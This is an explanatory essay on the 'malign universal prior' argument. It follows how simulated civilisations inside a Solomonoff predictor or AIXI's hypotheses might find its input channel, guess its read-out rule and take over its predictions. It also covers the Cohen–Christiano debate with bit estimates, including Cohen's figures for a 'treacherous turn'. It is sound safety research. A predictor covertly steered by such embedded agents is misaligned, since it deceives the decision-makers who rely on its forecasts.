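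$$s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))$$

In a closed universe, $F$ ignores $a(t)$.

Suppose $F$ applies the Game of Life rules to the whole grid and then overwrites one cell, C, making it live if the action is 1 and dead if it is 0. If the region around C is otherwise empty, the rules alone would make C dead at every update. With the actions 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, C's state differs from what the rules predict at the first, third and fourth updates, which are exactly those where the action is 1.

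Now let C be one corner of a block, a square of four live cells that the rules preserve. If the input kills C, the other three cells survive with two live neighbours each, and the rules would revive C at the next update. Under the rules, C should therefore be live at every update, so the same five actions now cause violations at the second and fifth updates, when the action is 0. An inhabitant can learn only the bits that disagree with the rules from the violations, but once it has found C, it can read every action from C's state.

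To find C, the inhabitants need to know the rules exactly, record C and its eight neighbours at one tick and C again at the next, and repeat this often enough to rule out a faulty record. A birth takes three live neighbours, so if the region around C is empty, C's flickering affects no other cell. Distant inhabitants would therefore also need to build an instrument close enough for C to change which of the instrument's cells live or die.

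The inhabitants would then have found a place where their known physics fails, but they would not yet know whether there is a sender. An undiscovered law might set C from the digits of π, or C might be random. They can test any particular law, but evidence for a sender has to come from the bits themselves, such as a match between the bits and the actions that the inhabitants predict by simulating AIXI.

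An input is much harder to find in a universe with chance. Suppose the program sets 1,001 scattered cells by independent coin flips at every tick. To add a hidden input, it flips coins for 1,000 of them and sets the last one so that the number of live cells in the group is odd if the action is 1 and even if it is 0. Any 1,000 of the cells, even if they include the last one, still behave as independent fair coins whatever the actions are, so an inhabitant could watch them forever and learn nothing about the action. To read it, the inhabitant has to know which cells form the group, record all 1,001 at the same tick, and know to check whether the number of live cells is odd or even.

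A region of 10,000 cells contains more than $10^{1400}$ groups of this size, but the inhabitants don't have to treat them all as equally likely. Describing an arbitrary group takes over 4,600 bits, so a program that used one would have negligible weight. Groups with short descriptions, such as every tenth cell along a line, have far more weight and are also easier to guess. But some groups with short descriptions are still hard to find, because a brief pseudo-random procedure can scatter the cells so thoroughly that discovering the procedure would take an enormous amount of computation.

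Even with the right group, the inhabitants may see nothing unusual, because AIXI's actions could look like fair coin flips. No statistical test of the record alone would then reveal the channel. The inhabitants would have to predict the actions independently and check whether the record matched. A biased channel would be easier to detect. If AIXI independently chose 1 with a probability of 60% at each tick, instead of the 50% expected by chance, each tick would give about 0.029 bits of evidence on average. It would take about 700 ticks to favour a channel by a million to one.

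Some inputs are undetectable in principle. Suppose the program combines each action with a random tape bit that affects nothing else in the universe, so that C is live if exactly one of the two is 1. For any given tape, changing the action changes C, so the universe has an input channel. But the inhabitants don't know the tape bit, and to them C is live with probability 1/2 whichever action arrives, so no amount of observation or intelligence can recover the action. They could assume that all the hidden bits are 0, but after $n$ actions that is true of only one tape in $2^n$.

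### Tests of whether our own universe is a simulation

Physicists and philosophers have asked whether people could discover that our universe is a computer simulation (the simulation hypothesis). Some of the evidence they propose would show that a computer produces our physics, but showing that something outside is influencing events would require different evidence.

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) starts from simulations that physicists already run. To calculate the strong nuclear force, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, in volumes a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across. The paper assumes that our universe runs on a cubic grid of the same kind, using the method that needs the least computation, with no corrections for the errors it introduces.

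On such a grid, a particle with low momentum behaves almost the same whichever way it moves, but at extreme energies the relation between its energy and momentum depends on the angle between its path and the grid's axes. The spacing of the grid also limits how much energy a particle can have. The best place to look for these effects is in cosmic rays, which include the most energetic particles anyone has observed.

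Ordinary physics already predicts a cutoff in cosmic-ray energies. Protons above a certain energy lose energy when they collide with photons of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, puts the cutoff at about $5 \times 10^{19}$ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues give about $6 \times 10^{20}$. The simulation grid's own energy limit can't be far below the energies that astronomers observe. Beane and colleagues therefore estimate that this limit is at least about $10^{20}$ electronvolts, so the grid spacing is at most about $10^{-27}$ metres. Measurements of the muon's magnetism and of the strength of electromagnetism gave bounds hundreds to thousands of times weaker.

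If the grid spacing were close to this maximum, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. With a much finer grid, collisions with background photons would limit the rays' energies before the grid did, hiding the effect. The test therefore can't rule out a fine grid. Beane and colleagues also acknowledge that all but very early simulations would probably include corrections that mask most signs of a grid, and that a background field with a preferred direction could also break rotational symmetry. They still argue that simulators with finite resources would have to use some nonzero spacing, so discovery would always be possible in principle.

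In the model above, evidence of a grid tells us about the form of $F$ but doesn't settle whether any $a(t)$ exists. The inhabitants of the Game of Life could discover their grid whether or not anything was overwriting C. A grid doesn't establish that a computer is involved either, since space could be discrete. This kind of test is also designed to detect shortcuts in an imitation of continuous physics, but programs in the universal prior gain no weight by saving computation, and a universe like the Game of Life doesn't approximate anything.

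Beane and colleagues mention a proposal by the physicists Hsu and Zee that a creator could use the cosmic microwave background to send a message to the universe's inhabitants without intervening again. A readable message there might be impressive evidence of a creator, but it could have been part of the initial conditions, so finding it wouldn't give the inhabitants a channel on which to expect further data.

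Wolpert considers what follows if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, meaning that a Turing machine can compute in advance everything we can measure. No experiment could then rule out that our measurements are the output of a program. Wolpert does not assume that the thesis is true of our universe, and its truth would not show that anyone was running such a program.

The inhabitants also could not find an input by testing whether their history is computable. AIXI is uncomputable, so over an endless run its actions need not follow any program, and a universe affected by those actions could have a history that no program would generate without input. But the inhabitants would only ever have a finite record, which a program can reproduce by listing it, so they could never establish that the full history was uncomputable.

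The philosopher David Chalmers argues in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *Reality+*, that nobody can prove they are outside a simulation, because simulators could simulate any evidence to the contrary. The argument applies most fully to what he calls a perfect simulation. He defines this in a Nautilus interview, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, as one that simulates physics perfectly, so that everything evolves as it would in the corresponding physical world. Its inhabitants have nothing to find because the two worlds have the same history. An input that overwrites a cell falls outside this definition because it makes events depart from the physics, but an input that looks like chance might still fit it.

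An imperfect simulation could also go unnoticed. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out that brains are noisy, so a neuron that fired a femtosecond later would still contribute to humanlike behaviour. If outside data changed events no more than the usual noise does, inhabitants would have as much trouble detecting the data as in the model with 1,001 cells.

Chalmers thinks that people could get strong evidence that they live in a simulation. Laws of physics that held only approximately might be a sign of a computer's shortcuts. If the simulators lifted the Sydney Harbour Bridge and turned it upside down, that would be a sign of outside intervention, like the overwritten cell but on a much larger scale. Even then, Chalmers says, a magical world or a hallucination could explain what people saw.

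Chalmers also distinguishes pure simulations, in which everything is simulated, from impure ones. In an impure simulation, someone's brain is outside the simulation, like Neo's in the film *The Matrix*, and it receives sensory signals from the simulation and sends motor signals back. AIXI has a similar relationship to its environment programs. If its actions moved a body in one of the simulated universes, inhabitants who examined that body closely enough would find movements with no cause in their own physics.

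### When watching is worth the cost

The inhabitants can use the conditional strategy without being certain that they have found a channel, because watching a likely place can take few resources. Suppose the place has probability $p$ of being an input channel from a target they can influence, they value that influence at $G$, and they value the resources needed to watch the place and prepare the answers at $c$. The plan is worthwhile if $pG > c$. If $p$ is one in a billion, $G$ must be more than a billion times $c$, which is conceivable if they could influence the future of another universe by using only the resources needed to monitor one cell.

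Watching for a channel takes more resources as the number of candidates grows. The inhabitants may easily watch a few places with short descriptions, but watching every group of cells that could carry a hidden signal would take far more. To recognise the data, they must also simulate the target well enough to predict some of its actions. For example, they might start with odds of $2^{30}$ to 1 against a channel. If 50 bits then match their prediction, which would happen by chance once in $2^{50}$ trials, the odds become $2^{20}$ to 1 in favour, or about a million to one.

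The inhabitants may not be able to wait for that much evidence. AIXI's environment has to return an observation and a reward after every action, and whatever is at the output channel counts as the program's answer. If each action and each answer is one bit long, waiting for the 50th action means leaving the first 49 answers to chance, and the program has only a $2^{-49}$ chance of remaining consistent with AIXI's data until then. The inhabitants would have to answer from the first action onward, before they know whether the signal is genuine. This is practical if they have worked out the answers in advance and can give each one by setting a single cell, since a false alarm then wastes only some work. If a single action is 50 bits long, they can check it before answering.

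The inhabitants' answer must also reach the output channel in time. No effect in the Game of Life travels faster than one cell per tick, so if the input and output channels are N cells apart, the program must wait at least N ticks between reading an action and printing an answer. If it waits less, the inhabitants can answer only by predicting the action before it arrives.

In a program for pure sequence prediction, $p$ is zero everywhere, so watching for an input channel is useless, however little effort it takes. Inhabitants who can't tell which kind of program is running their universe have to reduce $p$ to allow for this possibility.

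## Whether inhabitants can work out which part of their world is read

An input channel can leave a trace in a simulated universe because it changes what happens there, but an output channel leaves none. The read-out rule copies some feature of the universe onto the output tape without affecting the universe. The inhabitants therefore have to decide which part of their world to control without seeing what the rule reads, whether the target is a sequence predictor or AIXI.

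In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued, in a forum reply to Christiano's original post, that this defeats the attack. Christiano defended his argument in the comments, and the two debated at length how much the inhabitants could know and how much they would need to know.

### A tape that nobody inside can see

Cohen describes the universal prior as a mixture of Turing machines instead of programs for one universal machine. Each machine's table specifies, for every combination of internal state and symbols under the heads, what to do on the work tapes and whether to print 0, 1 or nothing on the output tape. Machines with fewer states get more weight, those with the same number get equal weight, and random bits fill the input tape.

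In this model, the instructions for the work tapes are the physics of the simulated universe, and the instructions for the output tape are the read-out rule. The output tape is write-only, so nothing on it ever affects the work tapes. Take two machines, R and S, that differ only in their output instructions. They contain the same inhabitants, who do the same experiments and get the same results. For any evidence $e$ that the inhabitants could collect,

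$$\frac{P(R\mid e)}{P(S\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid R)}{P(e\mid S)}\cdot\frac{P(R)}{P(S)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(S)}$$

because $e$ is equally likely under both machines. Even if one of the work tapes happened to hold a perfect copy of the output tape, the inhabitants would have no way of telling that it did.

Christiano doesn't dispute this. In his account, the inhabitants never get feedback on whether their efforts work. They can discover the physics by experiment, but their beliefs about the read-out rule have to come from $P(R)$ and $P(S)$, the rules' prior weights. The disagreement is about how much they can infer from those weights.

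Cohen thinks inhabitants can learn almost nothing about which part of their world is read, partly because of a symmetry. Swapping "print 0" and "print 1" throughout any machine's output instructions gives another machine with the same number of states, and therefore the same weight, whose output is the opposite at every step. So even if inhabitants find a promising place in their universe and learn to control it perfectly, for every machine in which their action prints a 1, there is an equally likely machine in which it prints a 0.

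### Guessing among 3^80 tables

Cohen illustrates how little the inhabitants would know with a machine that has ten states, an input tape and two work tapes, all with binary symbols. There are eight combinations of symbols under the three heads, so the table has 80 entries. Each entry has three possible output instructions, so there are $3^{80}$ ways to fill in the output part, about $1.5\times10^{38}$. Cohen assumes the inhabitants know everything else about the machine. Even if they found that state 7 organises everything important in their universe, this wouldn't make it any more likely to print something, because the output instructions are independent of the rest of the table.

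Cohen compares this with an impossibility result from information theory. Let $r_i$ be the probability that rule $i$ is the true one, and let $g_i$ be the probability that the inhabitants act as if it were. Since they have no evidence about the true rule, their choice is independent of it, and

$$\sum_i r_i\log_2 g_i\;\le\;\sum_i r_i\log_2 r_i=-H$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the rule is. On average, the inhabitants lose at least $H$ bits by having to guess. For $3^{80}$ equally likely tables, $H$ is about 127 bits. Intelligence doesn't appear anywhere in the inequality, so a civilisation that has studied the problem for a billion years is no better off than one that picks a table at random.

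The inequality is correct, and Christiano used the same one to argue that the data should favour the attackers. But it bounds an average of logarithms, while the universal prior adds up weights. Suppose one rule has probability 1/4 and 768 others have probability 1/1,024 each, so the entropy is 8 bits. Inhabitants who always act on the most likely rule are right with probability 1/4, so they keep a quarter of the weight and lose only 2 bits. They do badly under the other rules, but programs with those rules drop out of the sum. This advantage disappears when all the rules are equally likely, because every guess is then right with the same probability. The impossibility result therefore depends on the assumption that the inhabitants can't rank the rules.

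Cohen also doubts that rational inhabitants would act on a guess. He imagines a slot machine with two arms, one that always pays 0.9 and one that pays either 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensible player takes the 0.9. Only a strange player would flip a coin, become convinced on heads that the second arm pays 1, and pull it. Cohen thinks Christiano's inhabitants resemble the strange player, since they must pick one read-out rule from an enormous number and spend resources as if it were true. He grants that each such departure from rationality may take only a few bits to specify. But if Christiano's argument requires one at every step, the inhabitants' pursuit of their goals explains very little of what they do.

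Christiano replies that inhabitants who want influence can guess at random, so their best strategy will do at least as well as that. Cohen argues instead that no strategy can overcome their ignorance of which part of their world is read, so even the best one must be nearly worthless, and random guessing can't be better than the best.

Cohen and Christiano disagree in a similar way about whether attackers can save resources by acting with only a low probability. Cohen compares this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which reduces the average cost to $1 but reduces the average benefit by the same proportion. Christiano answers that influence over a prediction doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. If the attackers have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they hold 99.9% of the total. If they act only half the time, the ratio falls to 500 to 1 and they still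 hold 99.8%. At a probability of 1%, the ratio is 10 to 1 and they hold about 91%. Christiano's answer works only for attackers who begin with a large advantage in weight.

### "x then 1" against "x then 0"

The symmetry between 0 and 1 may not rule out influencing a single bit. Cohen asked whether all actions are equally good for inhabitants who care only that the next output bit is 1. Christiano said no, because they want a 1 to follow the particular sequence that the target has already observed.

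Suppose the target has observed 0110 and the inhabitants want it to predict a 1. They guess that the read-out rule detects very energetic photons sent in a certain direction, and use a high frequency for 1 and a low frequency for 0. They send low, high, high, low, high. Under a rule that reads the frequencies as they intend, the program prints 01101. Under the opposite rule, which has the same weight, it prints 10010.

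The opposite rule doesn't make the target predict a 0. Its output is wrong from the first bit, so the observations have already eliminated it. The two rules contribute as follows:

| | Intended rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 01101 | 10010 |
| Adds weight to "0110 then 1" | yes | no |
| Adds weight to "0110 then 0" | no | no |

If each rule gives its program a weight of $2^{-90}$, and all other programs that fit 0110 together give each continuation a weight of $2^{-100}$, the signal raises the predicted probability of a 1 from one half to 1,025/1,026. The symmetry wastes half of the two rules' combined weight, which is a loss of one bit.

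In this example, Cohen's symmetry still makes 01101 exactly as likely as its opposite, 10010, for any pair of machines that differ only by the swap, but it doesn't make 01101 as likely as 01100. More generally, the inhabitants can't change how often outputs have a property if exactly one output in every pair of opposites has it. Starting with a 1 is such a property, and Christiano agreed that the inhabitants have no power over it. Starting with 01101 isn't, because in most pairs neither output starts that way.

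So the inhabitants can't favour a 1 before the target has observed anything, and afterwards they can do so only if they know or guess what it has observed. When Cohen asked what happens if they don't know the sequence, the reply had to rely on the lottery over sequences described earlier.

The inhabitants must also send the final bit with a signal they have already used. In Cohen's table, each entry can print 0 or 1 independently of the others. If the inhabitants used a new signal that triggered an unused entry, they couldn't tell from the past data what it would print, and 0 and 1 would again be equally likely. Reusing the high frequency triggers an entry that has already printed two correct 1s. A rule could still read the first four signals normally and reverse the fifth, but it would have to encode when to switch, which makes it longer.

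The honest hypothesis has the same difficulty with 0 and 1. A program that finds a camera's recording on a hard disk also has to specify which direction of magnetisation counts as 1. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the weight of both hypotheses, so their ratio doesn't change. Xu's remark that printing a cell's value directly is simpler than printing its opposite doesn't contradict this, because the reversal takes an extra instruction in some programming languages but none in Cohen's tables.

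### Rules that are simpler than others

Christiano's main reply is that Cohen has chosen the wrong set of read-out rules. None of the $3^{80}$ tables prints what a camera sees. The machine uses each entry over and over to update the universe, so a table that prints a bit at a given entry prints it whenever that combination of state and symbols comes up anywhere. Christiano supposes that the physics is the Game of Life and that state 23 updates cells with three live neighbours. A rule that prints 0 whenever the machine enters state 23 is very different from a rule that reads the magnetic patches on one moving hard disk. Reading the disk takes many extra states, used only to find and interpret it.

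The relevant set therefore contains all the ways of adding states to a given physics so that the machine prints something. The prior gives less weight to machines with more states, so these ways are not equally likely. Cohen accepted that some output rules need more extra states than others. This lets the inhabitants narrow down the likely rules, because they can calculate which ones are short without observing the output tape. They need to know only their own physics and the kind of machine that the target's prior favours.

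The inhabitants can then ask whether the best channel they can control is more likely to be read than a camera whose builders knew nothing about the machine. Christiano supposes, with made-up numbers, that $2^{-1000}$ of all the ways of extending a physics read one particular camera, while $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilisation could influence. On these figures, a guess that the machine reads the highest-energy events is almost certainly wrong, but it is still $2^{400}$ times as likely to be right as a guess that it reads the camera.

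Suppose that a universe contains many cameras and that the rule reads number 12,041. Cohen had argued that the probability that the inhabitants act on the belief that this camera is connected to the output is lower than the probability that it is connected. On this argument, their guesses at best match the true distribution, and they will often not act at all because they gain little by acting on such an uncertain guess. This seems right for one camera among many similar ones. But the inhabitants can ignore camera 12,041 and use the place most likely to be read, and they can ignore every rule that would read something beyond their control.

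The size of the gap depends on how many rules can read something the inhabitants control. The Game of Life gives some idea of which rules they might try. If the universe starts with a few live cells in a tiny region and the rest of the grid is dead, rules that read a cell in that region are simpler than most rules that read a distant one. The probabilities of reading the different cells can't add up to more than 1, so at most a thousand cells can each have a probability of one in a thousand, and almost all cells in an unbounded grid must have a far lower one. The inhabitants could write their sequence into one well-placed cell over successive ticks.

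Cohen argues that a simple region like this one is the last place the inhabitants should expect the rule to read. They can influence a prediction only if their machine has a large share of the weight after conditioning on the data, and such a machine is probably among the simplest that print those data. If the output came from a simple region with simple contents, a much shorter program could have printed it without computing a whole civilisation. The inhabitants should therefore expect the rule to read the most complex and interesting features of their world, which are hard to control. If one person in a thousand cares about the universal prior, the other 999 are unlikely to let that person reshape society for its sake.

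This inference works for a region that nobody has tampered with. If a cell blinks on and off forever, a short program can print its contents without simulating a civilisation next to it. But if the inhabitants write a camera's recording into the cell, Cohen's shorter program no longer prints what the cell contains. The cell's location can still have a short description, however complicated the inhabitants make its contents.

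### One signal for many rules

The entropy argument treats the inhabitants as if they could act on only one rule at a time. Christiano points out that they can act on many. If a signal reaches every rule in some set $S$, the weight it captures is

$$\sum_{i\in S} r_i$$

For example, if there are $2^{127}$ equally likely rules and one signal produces the right output under $2^{107}$ of them, the inhabitants lose 20 bits instead of 127. They are still just as uncertain about which rule is true, but much of that uncertainty is about differences that don't affect the result.

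Christiano's examples of such signals are extravagant. The inhabitants could arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, send bits out to infinity at unprecedented energies, build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same sequence, or alter how matter is distributed when the universe comes apart. They could also make their sequence the most common output of some recording procedure, so that a rule that selects the most frequent pattern would pick it out. In another example, physicists run experiments at such high energies that the machine enters a combination of state and symbols that never occurs in nature, which triggers a previously unused output instruction.

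Copying the sequence is the simplest of these methods. Christiano expects that, for many kinds of rules, the chance of being read rises in proportion to the number of copies. The inhabitants would then gain about 10 bits from a thousand copies and about 20 from a million. Other methods work for different kinds of rules, and the inhabitants can use them all together as long as no two interfere. Many of these methods would take few resources for a civilisation that controls a universe.

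Christiano expects most rules to remain out of the inhabitants' reach, for instance because they start printing too early. He considers this harmless because most rules don't read the camera either.

Cohen first described the inhabitants as completely ignorant of their output, but he withdrew this during the exchange because they know that the output probably has a short description relative to their physics. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe, that string becomes easier to describe relative to the universe, so their machine becomes slightly more likely to print it or a simple variation on it. Cohen still thought this gave them extremely limited and imprecise control. Someone who wanted outside observers to believe that virtue is rewarded might make that slightly more likely by rewarding virtuous people nearby, but Cohen could see no way to be much more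 precise.

How much he conceded depends on whether one measures the change in a string's weight as a difference or a ratio. A typical string of 1,000 random bits has a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$. Suppose the inhabitants write it in a place where the physics, the initial conditions and the read-out rule take 150 bits in total to specify. Its weight is then at least $2^{-150}$. Both weights are minute, so in absolute terms the string has become only slightly likelier, but it has also become $2^{850}$ times likelier. The ratio matters to a predictor that has observed most of the string, because it compares the string only with others that begin the same way.

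### A universe whose points are all alike

A commenter on the forum post that proposed the conditional strategy against AIXI makes another objection in a few lines of pseudocode. The program sets up a universe and an empty list. At each step it adds the state of the point (0,0) to the list and advances the universe by one tick. When the list equals the sequence observed so far, the program returns the current state of (0,0) as its prediction. The commenter then supposes that every point in the universe is indistinguishable from every other, and claims that this is true of ours. The point (0,0) is the output channel, but its coordinates exist only in the program, so nothing inside the universe marks it and the inhabitants can't find it.

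Another commenter replied that something must break the symmetry. If a deterministic universe has the same laws everywhere and starts with every point in the same state, all points have the same surroundings and change in the same way at every tick. The universe stays uniform forever, so it never contains inhabitants. For inhabitants to exist, either the initial conditions or the updates must differ between points.

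If the initial conditions make the difference, the reply succeeds. The simplest program that places a small pattern of live cells on an empty grid puts it at or near the origin of its coordinates, so inhabitants who work out where the pattern began have also found the most likely location of (0,0).

The commenter also suggested that chance might break the symmetry, but the objection still largely holds in that case. Suppose the program initially sets every cell of an unbounded grid by an independent coin flip. Different regions then develop differently, so inhabitants can tell one place from another. But the coin flips follow the same probabilities everywhere, so no feature of a place makes it more likely to be the origin. A civilisation could map everything it can reach and still not know where (0,0) is, or whether it lies within reach.

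Even so, the inhabitants can write the same sequence in many places. If they control a fraction $\varphi$ of all the points, the chance that (0,0) is among them is about $\varphi$, a penalty of $\log_2(1/\varphi)$ bits. For one point in a million, the penalty is about 20 bits. Controlling a single known region of an unbounded grid isn't enough, because the region is a vanishing fraction of it. Civilisations would have to arise throughout the universe and independently adopt the same plan, which is possible if they all reason the same way.

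As written, the pseudocode also starts recording at the first tick, so the inhabitants could use such a program only if its rule started recording later or in response to a trigger.

### Inhabitants who would rather not interfere

Cohen's further argument applies even if the inhabitants can find the channel. Suppose they believe that someone is running their machine because its output matches useful data, and that the run will end as soon as the output is wrong. They can then infer that the output has so far resembled a stream of data from a world that contains computers, without any help from them. Their safest policy is therefore not to interfere with it.

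Cohen writes that attempting a treacherous turn "would be suicide" for the inhabitants. A few might want to end their world at exactly the right moment for some benefit elsewhere, but he expects many more to support keeping the simulation going. In a later set of bit estimates, he supposed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to influence their output do so to survive, which leaves one in 32 as attackers. This argument about motives may be convincing, but on Cohen's own figure it lowers the attackers' weight by only 5 bits.

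Christiano answers that he has a different situation in mind, in which the channel hasn't printed anything yet. The inhabitants then have no successful record to protect, and if they do nothing, the program will almost certainly fail to match anyone's data. Cohen doubts that many simple machines work this way. He expects most to start printing long before intelligent life appears, since waiting for it would require a cumbersome description of what to wait for. Christiano gives the reply that Xu reports, that the honest hypothesis has to specify a starting time too.

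The fear of being switched off also depends on somebody running the machines and stopping those that make mistakes. Christiano instead supposes that people in the target's universe only reason about what such machines would print.

### The camera against the best channel

Christiano acknowledges two advantages of the camera. It comes earlier in history than the inhabitants' signals, and its world has fewer interesting things in it. A rule such as "find an unusual structure and read from it" has fewer candidates on Earth in 2020 than in a universe that a civilisation has spent billions of years rebuilding. Christiano considers these effects small. The inhabitants can devote a larger fraction of their universe to signals than people devote to cameras, and can keep the signals going for a larger fraction of its history. He tentatively concludes that this would give them an overwhelming advantage.

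Christiano also challenged Cohen to describe any rule that outputs a camera's bits for which Christiano couldn't find a simpler rule that outputs bits under a civilisation's control. Cohen didn't propose one. He objected to the comparison because the inhabitants must not only be read but also write the sequence that this particular camera records, so the bits that single out the camera seem to count against them as well. Christiano thinks that far fewer bits count against them, only those for the lottery among important predictors.

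Cohen showed that the inhabitants can't learn from any observation which rule reads their world, and that they can't use the output to correct a mistaken guess. Christiano showed that the attack doesn't require them to know the rule, since a guess can be very unlikely and still have more weight than the honest hypothesis. Neither worked out the lengths of read-out rules for any universe, not even for the Game of Life, so the claim that deliberate signals are easier to read than cameras rests on examples and Christiano's judgement.

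## Whether the attacker or the honest hypothesis has the shorter description

The read-out rule is only one part of a program's length. To find out which hypothesis dominates a prediction, one has to add up everything each program must specify. The honest hypothesis has three parts:

$$H = P_T + I_T + R_T$$

Here $P_T$ is the number of bits for the physics of the target's universe, $I_T$ the number for its initial conditions, and $R_T$ the number for the rule that finds the target's sensor. The attacker hypothesis has the same three parts for a different universe, plus two more for the luck its inhabitants need:

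$$A = P_A + I_A + R_A + \log_2\frac{1}{f} + \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

As before, $f$ is the fraction of the universe's histories in which the inhabitants attempt the scheme and control the channel that the program reads, and $q$ is the probability that they then choose the target's sequence. As long as both hypotheses fit the data, the attackers' hypothesis has $2^{H-A}$ times the weight of the honest one.

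The figures in this example are invented. The honest hypothesis needs 230 bits: 60 for physics, 20 for initial conditions and 150 for finding a camera. The attackers' universe needs 40 bits for physics, 10 for initial conditions and 40 for a channel. If the attackers control the channel in one history out of a thousand, that adds 10 bits, and if they choose among a billion sequences, that adds another 30, for a total of 130. Their hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter than the honest one. But if a shorter rule could find the camera in 40 bits, the honest total would fall to 120, and the attackers' hypothesis would have about a thousandth of the honest one's weight.

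### Searching by computation instead of description

In 2018 the forum user X4vier published several objections to Christiano's argument. In the discussion that followed, a commenter argued that $A$ can't be smaller than $H$, because a manipulative program has to print correct predictions first and so must encode the deception as well as everything an honest program encodes.

Christiano compared this objection to arguing that a program for the whole universe must be longer than a program for the Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe includes simulating the Earth in 1997. The program for the universe can be shorter, because picking out one planet and one year takes extra instructions. The commenter reread the original post and withdrew the objection.

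The attackers' program likewise contains no description of the camera, because its inhabitants find the camera by computation. Their computations may contain the camera's data among countless other sequences, but selecting the right one still takes bits. Similarly, a short program can print the digits of π, and if those digits behave like random ones, any string of a thousand digits occurs somewhere among them, but specifying where typically takes about a thousand digits. The term $\log_2(1/q)$ accounts for the attackers' selection. They gain only if choosing from the sequences they care about takes fewer bits than choosing from all sequences.

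An honest program might use the same trick by simulating an agent that wants only to predict the target correctly. The forum post that proposed the conditional strategy argues that such a program would probably be longer. It would have to describe the agent's goal of predicting one particular universe, whereas a program that simulates physics need not describe the goals of the agents that the physics happens to produce.

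X4vier's objections mostly concern $R_A$ and $f$. X4vier objected that the most natural output channels start too early or lie out of reach, and Christiano replied that the camera's read-out rule is just as unnatural. X4vier then asked where the attackers' advantage comes from, since finding the sensor accounts for nearly all of the honest hypothesis's length. Christiano gave three sources: the inhabitants can use the least awkward channel available, they know what kind of universal prior they are trying to influence, and they can concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define importance.

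X4vier also doubted that inhabitants could recover their initial conditions. The present state of a Game of Life universe determines the next state, but it doesn't in general reveal the first state or how long ago it occurred. Some of the evidence may be moving away at the maximum speed, so nobody can catch up with it. Inhabitants who don't know the first state will struggle to calculate which channels have short descriptions. Christiano agreed that this might be hard in some universes, but if this difficulty stops the attack in 90% of them, the attackers lose only about 3 bits.

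The amount of computation required also reduces $f$ if it discourages the inhabitants, but Christiano conceded a more serious difficulty. Sometimes only an exact simulation of the target's history predicts the data well, and the inhabitants may be unable to run one. Suppose they use an approximation that gives each correct bit a probability of 99%, while the honest hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty. They lose about 0.0145 bits of weight for each bit of data, so a 100-bit lead is gone after roughly 7,000 bits. Christiano accepted that this could make the actual universal prior harmless once someone conditions it on real data. He added that it wouldn't reassure people who only reason about the prior, because they can't check the historical details either.

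### The anthropic update as a saving in bits

Let $\beta$ be the share of the prior's weight that falls on the sequences remaining after the anthropic update. Discarding everything else multiplies the weight of each remaining sequence by $1/\beta$, so Cohen measures the saving as $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits. If the camera's sequence takes 230 bits and $\beta$ is $2^{-200}$, the saving is 200 bits. The remaining 30 bits are enough to pick out one of about a billion equally likely sequences.

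Christiano prefers to estimate those 30 bits directly, by asking how many predictions the inhabitants want to influence. He thought that subtracting one very large unknown number from another was a poor way to estimate a small difference.

Xu guesses that few machines and decisions would interest the inhabitants, which corresponds to a saving of 30 to 40 bits. They would save more by ignoring all the sequences that nobody feeds to a predictor.

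A commenter in X4vier's thread explained that without this saving, the inhabitants would be guessing the target's data just as Solomonoff induction does, and would have only a small share of the weight behind each prediction.

Suppose they choose among the important sequences in proportion to the weights the prior gives them. The probability of choosing the camera's sequence is then $q = 2^{-H}/\beta$. Substituting this into the formula for $A$ gives

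$$H-A=\log_2\frac{1}{\beta}-\left(P_A+I_A+R_A+\log_2\frac{1}{f}\right)$$

The length of the honest hypothesis cancels out, so a camera that is harder to find adds the same number of bits to the attackers' description as to the honest one. In this model, the attackers' description is shorter if the anthropic update removes more bits than are needed for their universe, their channel and their success in controlling it. With the invented figures, the update removes 200 bits and the other three terms add 100, so the attackers have the same 100-bit lead as before.

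Christiano argued that if a program picked at random is more likely to produce a channel under some civilisation's control than an important prediction, then the civilisations control every important prediction. If it is less likely, they might take over a few at most.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen argued that the attackers have another rival besides the honest hypothesis, a program that makes the anthropic update itself. It would sample from the universal prior, keep only sequences that matter to decision-makers in important worlds, and print one of them with probability proportional to its weight. This program saves as many bits as the attackers do and needs as many to select the camera, but it has no inhabitants trying to deceive anyone. If it is shorter than the attackers' program, the predictions are mostly honest.

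In his original post, Christiano considered such a competitor and expected it to be too long, because describing a universal prior inside itself requires something like an interpreter, and even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes in the same language. Cohen replied that the inhabitants face the same overhead, because advanced civilisations arise only in universes that can support general computation. He expected universes that organise themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organise themselves into simple life.

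Cohen then quantified the comparison. He left out the bits needed to select the camera from the important sequences, because their number is the same for both programs.

| What the program must account for | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about a controllable output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to print important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
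| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the attackers | 96 | 47–277 |
| Direct program for the anthropic update | 30 | 18–100 |

On the point estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has about $7\times10^{19}$ times the weight. Cohen later revised the third item from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. This reduces the attackers' total to 81 bits and the direct program's advantage to 51 bits, or a factor of about $2\times10^{15}$.

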